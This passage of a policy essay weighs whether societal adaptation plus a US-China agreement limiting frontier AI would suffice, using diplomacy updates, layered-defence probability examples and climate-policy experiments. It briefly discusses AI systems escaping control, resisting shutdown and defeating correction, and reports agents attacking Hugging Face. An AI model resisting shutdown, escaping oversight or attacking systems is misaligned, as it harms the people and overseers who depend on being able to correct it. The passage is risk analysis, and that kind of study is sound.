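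A council of experts could make the decision instead, but governments would have to agree on what to ask it. One government might care mainly about losing control of AI and another about mass unemployment. Governments might also see the council as a threat to their sovereignty if its decision were binding, and they could ignore it if not. Finke also considers narrower scientific goals, such as a mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements or a complete explanation of how a model produces its outputs. Many AI developers treat such a proof as impractical, and researchers have not agreed on what would count as a complete explanation.

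Society's readiness is even harder to judge. Finke suggests that each government could submit a plan for dealing with advanced AI, but a good plan does not show that anybody can carry it out. Governments could measure how quickly hospitals install security updates or how many companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. These figures would be useful, but they describe readiness for known dangers, and relaxing the limits would allow systems that nobody has seen. Companies that stood to profit from relaxed limits would also work hard to meet the exact targets, whether or not society became safer.

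A long period without accidents would not show that the limits could safely be lifted either. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If incidents fell to zero while the limits were in force, that would show that people could handle the permitted systems, but it would give little evidence about stronger ones. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also interrupt such a period by causing an incident on purpose.

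Measures of preparedness are therefore more useful as minimum requirements than as proof of safety. If hospitals were slow to fix security flaws, that would be a good reason not to raise a limit, but fixing them quickly would be only weak evidence that raising it was safe. Finke expects governments to raise the limit gradually, which would at least let them look for problems after each step.

### Where diplomacy stands

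Governments are still far from any of this. Scher and colleagues imagine reaching their agreement in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. Their governments open secure channels, exchange confidential information about powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance.
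3. They negotiate limits and test the methods of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the pause to work on AI safety, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world develops superintelligence cautiously, using what it has learned.

As of December 2026, diplomacy has reached parts of the first two stages. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed on the channel for reporting serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared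 testing methods could help with a later agreement, but neither government has promised to announce its training runs or reveal where its chips are.

Trump and Xi met again in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The public knows of it because Bessent described it on television. An unwritten understanding may still influence both armies, but without a text, nobody can check whether they comply.

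The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention legally binds countries that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or limit how capable AI may become. China has not signed it. The United States signed it that year, but a signature without ratification does not bind a country to its terms.

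| Measure | Legally binding? | Limits frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | No | No |
| US-China incident channel | The announcements set no legal duty to report | No |
| Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI | No | No, it concerns only use |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for countries that ratify it | No |

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow development. At the summit, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI but, according to VOA, also said "we have to watch it". The two governments seem willing to reduce misunderstandings but not to compete less.

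### Could a crisis change this?

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British think tank Chatham House, think binding international coordination on AI is close to impossible at present but that a crisis could change this. The first claim fits the evidence well. Even Scher and colleagues, who propose such an agreement, say that the political will for it does not exist.

The second half is plausible but less certain. Disasters have led to stricter international rules before, but the events of 2026 give this view only modest support. The dialogue and the incident channel came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation. If the alarm helped to produce them, it got the two governments talking but did not lead them to agree on a limit. A worse incident might achieve more, or it might make agreement harder. If an AI system damaged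 a country's power grid, that country might suspect its rival of a deliberate attack. The incident channel would then be valuable if each side believed what the other told it.

A crisis also could not speed up engineering much. If one happened in 2027, governments would have to rely on existing methods. They could count chips, install cameras, slow the connections between chips and switch some data centres off. That might be enough for an emergency pause lasting months, especially if both governments were frightened enough to let inspectors in. A pause lasting years would need less intrusive checks, because the fear that made governments accept inspectors would probably fade. Most of those checks would take one to five years to develop, so governments would have to start work on them before the crisis.

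## Whether adaptation and an agreement together would be enough

Suppose governments do start that work early, sign an agreement that holds at first, and keep paying for defences at home. Whether this would be enough depends on the aim, which could be to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe, reduce it to a level people would accept, or survive until researchers know how to make advanced AI safe.

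### Enough for what?

Adaptation and an agreement could not eliminate the risk. Attackers can already download capable models, inspectors would miss some data centres, and some defences would fail. No other realistic policy would eliminate the risk either, so eliminating it is too strict a test for choosing between policies.

To judge whether a risk is acceptable, people have to agree on the highest probability they will accept and the period it covers. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 10% over ten years, 39% over 50 and 63% over a century. Keeping the risk over a century below 1% requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000 or less.

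People also disagree about how large the risk is to begin with. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, so adaptation and an agreement would have to prevent about 99 in 100 such catastrophes to reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 a year. The computing professor Hussein Abbass calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" and thinks the situation is still controllable, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. GZERO Media's commentary *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* predicts "crisis risks" such as serious cyberattacks, which could cause panic and deaths but would not end civilisation. If that is right, good defences and fairly modest limits might be enough.

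Surviving until researchers solve the problem is a more achievable aim, because the risk has to stay low for only a limited time. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe in each year that adaptation and the agreement are in place, and *s* the chance in each year that researchers find a solution, if there has been no catastrophe first. The probability that the catastrophe comes before the solution is

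*r* / (*r* + *s* − *rs*).

With *r* at 1%, this is about 9% if *s* is 10%, 17% if *s* is 5%, and 50% if *s* is 1%. Halving the yearly risk helps about as much as doubling the speed of research. If nobody makes progress on safety during the time an agreement gains, the agreement only delays the catastrophe.

### Two layers of defence

The case for combining the two responses is that one may work when the other fails. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough for humanity to survive a global one. Extinction is most likely where all three layers are weak. An agreement to limit AI is a form of prevention, and most adaptation belongs to the other two layers.

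An example with invented numbers shows how much a second layer might add. In this example, a catastrophe will happen unless the agreement or adaptation stops it. The agreement fails with probability 0.4, and adaptation normally fails with probability 0.3.

| Case | Agreement fails | Adaptation fails, given that the agreement has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
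| Whatever breaks the agreement also weakens adaptation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| No adaptation to this harm is possible | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Adding adaptation to the agreement cuts the danger by 70% if their failures are independent, but by only 20% if the failures share a cause. In the shared-cause case, adaptation's failure rate is 0.3 only while the agreement holds, and 0.5 overall. A government that had tested its defences only while the agreement held would therefore be overconfident about them.

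When the failure rates of layers multiply in this way, halving the chance that a threat gets past any one layer halves the total risk, according to the entry on defence in depth at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. If the failures are independent, cutting the agreement's failure rate to 0.2 or adaptation's to 0.15 gives the same total risk, 0.06. But if the failures share a cause, making adaptation more reliable in good times does not reduce the 0.32, and only defences that still work after the agreement has collapsed would do so.

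Shared causes of failure matter more as the number of layers grows. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in 10 billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the safeguards are useless. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They also argue that a less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a more reliable one if its failures are unrelated to those of the others.

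The same reasoning applies to adaptation. Suppose an agreement has a 40% chance of breaking down, and a government can afford either an international warning network or a national stockpile of protective equipment. The network fails 10% of the time while the agreement holds, but 80% of the time after it breaks down, because members stop sharing information. The stockpile fails 40% of the time whether or not the agreement holds. The network is slightly more reliable overall, with a 38% failure rate. But there is a 32% chance that the agreement and the network both fail, compared with 16% for the agreement and the stockpile, so the stockpile is the better backup.

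### What could break both at once

Great-power conflict is the most obvious cause that could make adaptation and the agreement fail together. In a serious crisis over Taiwan, for example, the United States and China might expel each other's inspectors and resume training larger models. They might also stop warning each other about software flaws and start using those flaws to attack each other's power grids. Hospitals and water companies would then face their worst attacks just after the limits on AI had disappeared.

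Rivalry could do similar damage without a war. GZERO Media reports that Trump rejected the proposal to pace AI development because it might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. A government with that priority might also resist domestic rules that slow the use of AI, such as mandatory human oversight.

Weak state capacity would affect both responses more slowly. A government that can't hire enough engineers to secure its hospitals will probably struggle to staff an inspectorate too, and the hospitals and the inspectorate might compete for the same people.

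A sudden technical advance could be worse, because nobody would have time to adjust. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model on a few dozen chips, counting large clusters would no longer reveal much. The capability would also spread quickly, so defenders would have little of the preparation time they had planned on. Dung and Mai include abrupt jumps in capability among the conditions that could make several safety techniques fail at once.

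Defences also depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still delayed because roads and railways were not working and staff couldn't get there.

The failures could also be negatively correlated. A government that expects an agreement to collapse may work harder on its own defences, and the chance that both fail would then be below 0.12. But this requires the government to foresee the collapse early enough to build those defences.

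### What each response covers

How much the two layers overlap depends on the harm.

| Harm | What an agreement covers | What adaptation covers | What neither covers well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Slows the arrival of more dangerous models and limits who can train them | Repairs software, screens DNA orders, prepares for pandemics and punishes attackers | Attacks with models already in circulation, where attack is much cheaper than defence |
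| Sudden loss of control | Stops known developers from training the most dangerous systems | Limits what an AI system can reach, and helps contain weaker systems | A system built in secret that can defeat attempts to correct it |
| Gradual loss of influence | Slows the growth in the range of work that AI can do | Keeps people in important decisions and preserves the ability to work without AI | Competition that rewards handing decisions to models the agreement permits |

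The two responses overlap most on misuse, because defenders can use the time an agreement gains. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, told AFP that human misuse is probably the greater risk over the next year or two, as Prothom Alo reports.

Protection against a sudden loss of control to a very capable system has to come almost entirely from the agreement. Bengio and colleagues list resilience measures for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, synthetic media and manipulation. They also list some general measures, such as having people keep critical services running when an AI system fails, but none specifically for a system that has escaped control. The last row of the calculation is therefore the closest to this case. With its invented failure rate, Hubinger's 10% would fall to 4% over the decade, which is a large improvement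 but still far above 1 in 10,000 a year.

Neither response fully covers the gradual loss of influence, because an agreement on training is aimed at new models, but much of the harm could come from how people use old ones.

### The case that the pair is insufficient

One argument against relying on adaptation and an agreement is that an agreement delays the need to make advanced AI safe without removing it. Common Dreams also quotes Hubinger's view that researchers have no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and may not be on course to find one. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues ends with the world cautiously developing superintelligence. If researchers still did not know how to do so safely, the danger would be much the same as before, though society might be better prepared for the lesser harms.

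The limits would also become less effective over time. Better algorithms would make each permitted operation more useful, and political support could weaken. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what people give up to be safe, such as a system's performance. As an extreme example, they imagine a proposal to build only the kind of AI that existed in 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but doing without everything invented since would be such a large sacrifice that many developers would ignore the proposal. An agreement that froze AI today would start with a much smaller safety tax, but the tax would rise every year as people thought of more uses for a better model. A treaty can include penalties for those who ignore it, but the temptation to weaken or leave it would still grow.

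A state may also leave. Suppose the United States and China each have a 3% chance of leaving in any year, and the agreement ends if either does. It then has about a 54% chance of lasting 10 years and about a 30% chance of lasting 20. The 3% figure is also invented, but the example shows that an agreement can be fragile over decades even if neither state is likely to leave in a given year.

Finally, people could gradually lose influence even if nobody trained another model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption lags far behind capability. If so, companies and governments could keep replacing people with existing models for years. A limit on training might even encourage this, because developers who could not compete by building larger models would compete harder to sell the ones they have.

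### The replies

Supporters of an agreement answer that safety research needs more time. Many people in the industry seem to agree. Prothom Alo reported that more than 1,000 technology employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, called on the American government in July 2026 to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI.

Dung and Mai's analysis gives a more specific reason to want time. If current safety techniques tend to fail together, adding more of the same kind helps little, and researchers need time to develop techniques that would fail under different conditions. One candidate is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain observations, answer questions and state how uncertain it is, but would not act in the world to pursue goals. Another is an agent designed not to resist being shut down. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alternatives in reserve so that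 developers could switch to them if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem.

But an agreement could obstruct this work. The long-term plan for Scientist AI involves training its main components from scratch, and a treaty that banned large new training runs might ban that too. Negotiators could exempt safety research, but inspectors would have to decide which projects qualified, and a dishonest government could describe almost any project as safety research. Some problems may also appear only in systems more capable than the agreement allows. The extra time is therefore more valuable if researchers can learn a lot from small or existing models, and nobody knows how much they can learn that way.

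The usual answer to the objection about postponement is that governments could keep a limit indefinitely. They would then never have to take the final step, and it would matter much less whether anyone could make superintelligence safe. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a limit on a dangerous technology can last more than half a century, although it did not prevent North Korea from leaving.

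An indefinite limit has to become safer over time, or the remaining risk accumulates. If the chance of a secret project causing a catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance over a century would be about 10%. To lower the annual chance as computing got cheaper, inspections would have to become more effective or more intrusive. A permanent limit would also mean giving up whatever advanced AI could have done for medicine, science and living standards. People who think safe superintelligence is impossible may accept that loss, but those who think it is 20 years away will want an agreement that can end.

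The chance that a state leaves is a weaker objection to an agreement than it seems, because even a failed agreement can have lasting benefits. If it collapsed after ten years, governments would keep the safety research, repaired software and medical stockpiles from those years. But developers who had spent the decade preparing might rush to train new systems. Whether the world ended up safer would depend on how far defences and safety research had advanced compared with the means of building dangerous systems.

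The replies to the concern about people gradually losing influence are weaker. An agreement could keep AI from becoming able to do some kinds of work, so states and companies would still depend on people for them. Legislators would also find it easier to regulate a technology that was not changing every few months. But they would still have to pass the laws, and those who did would worry about rival countries that had not. A second agreement, on how states and companies use AI, might help. Inspectors can count chips, but it is hard to see how they would check whether a minister or an AI model had really made a decision.

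Whether adaptation and an agreement would be enough depends on the aim. They would not eliminate the risk, but they could plausibly reduce misuse to a level many people would accept. For loss of control, they are best seen as a way to survive until research finds a solution, and would be enough only if that happened before the agreement failed. They would not be enough, in any of the three senses, against the gradual loss of influence unless governments also limited what they and their companies hand over to AI.

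### Does each response weaken the other?

Pursuing one response may weaken the other, contrary to the assumption made so far. If people trust society to adapt, they may see less need for a burdensome agreement. If governments sign an agreement, they may stop paying for defences. Researchers call it risk compensation when partial protection leads people to take more risks. Discussing one response can also have the opposite effect, called risk salience, by reminding people of the danger and making them more willing to support the other.

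Climate researchers have worried that talk of adaptation, such as building sea walls, would weaken support for cutting emissions. The evidence mostly goes against that worry. *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other* reports five experiments with a total of 4,800 participants in four countries. It found no sign that either response displaced the other, and weak signs that thinking about adaptation made people more supportive of mitigation.

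In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, participants read a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, cut emissions or protect against drought, depending on the version. In one experiment, political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result, but neither produced evidence that discussing adaptation reduced support for mitigation.

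Farmers would have to do much of the work of adapting to climate change and cutting farm emissions themselves. *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers. Some watched a video that presented cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop, as a way to adapt to climate change. Others watched a version about reducing emissions, and a control group watched nothing. The adaptation video increased support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions, while the emissions video had no significant effect. But neither video made a difference to whether growers applied for the cover crop subsidy that year.

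Some evidence suggests that adaptation can compete with an agreement for support. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation* (Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel, 2024), 2,182 people in Germany each divided €10 between cutting emissions and protecting Germany from climate damage. Participants who came to see a greater near-term risk to Germany gave more to adaptation, and those who came to see a greater long-term risk to the world gave more to mitigation. Because participants had to split a fixed sum, the experiment could not have shown support for both responses rising together. But governments have limited budgets too. If AI incidents at home mostly make voters want better cybersecurity, an international agreement could become a lower priority even though nobody has turned against it.

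Fear of displacement can also do harm. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* describes games in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster and one player acted as the policymaker. It reports that expecting people to relax their efforts undermined mitigation. This is a reason not to neglect hospital security in the hope that a more frightened public will demand a treaty.

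### How far the climate evidence transfers

These experiments are reassuring about ordinary people's attitudes, but those attitudes may not matter most for AI. A few governments and companies would decide whether to make an agreement, and some of them would lose a lot of money or power from it. They could cite good defences as a reason to refuse limits, even if the public wanted both defences and limits. An experiment on farmers or newspaper readers would not detect this.

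Climate adaptation may also remind people of the danger in a way AI adaptation does not. A sea wall is a visible sign that the sea is rising. When a company fixes 200 flaws in a browser, most users notice nothing, and if no serious attacks follow, they may conclude that there was never much to worry about. The experiments also measured reactions soon after people read or watched something, whereas confidence in AI defences would build over years.

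There is even less evidence about complacency after an agreement. Reviewing earlier research, Byfuglien and colleagues note that focusing first on mitigation did not change attitudes to adaptation in the five experiments across four countries. But thinking about mitigation for a few minutes is very different from seeing leaders sign a treaty and announce that they have dealt with the danger. Mengesha argues that institutions unable to respond to failures must rely increasingly on prevention, and that even prevention that worked 99% of the time would probably not contain everything. Complacency would therefore be most dangerous under an agreement that seemed to be working well.

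It is hard to see adaptation and international coordination displacing each other in AI policy yet, because governments have done so little of either. For now, AI development takes far more resources from both than either takes from the other. Bengio and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in total for projects to protect society's systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it will fund. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project to build data centres involves pledges of $500 billion over four years.

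If displacement did occur, its effect would depend on the harm. Suppose confidence in adaptation raised the agreement's chance of failure from 0.4 to 0.6. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both occur would be 0.18, much better than the 0.4 from the agreement alone. If they share a cause, it would be 0.48, which is worse than the agreement alone. For a harm to which nobody can adapt, the danger would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Governments can therefore promote defences against fraud and cyberattacks without much worry about displacement, as long as they don't present those defences as protection against losing control of a superintelligence.
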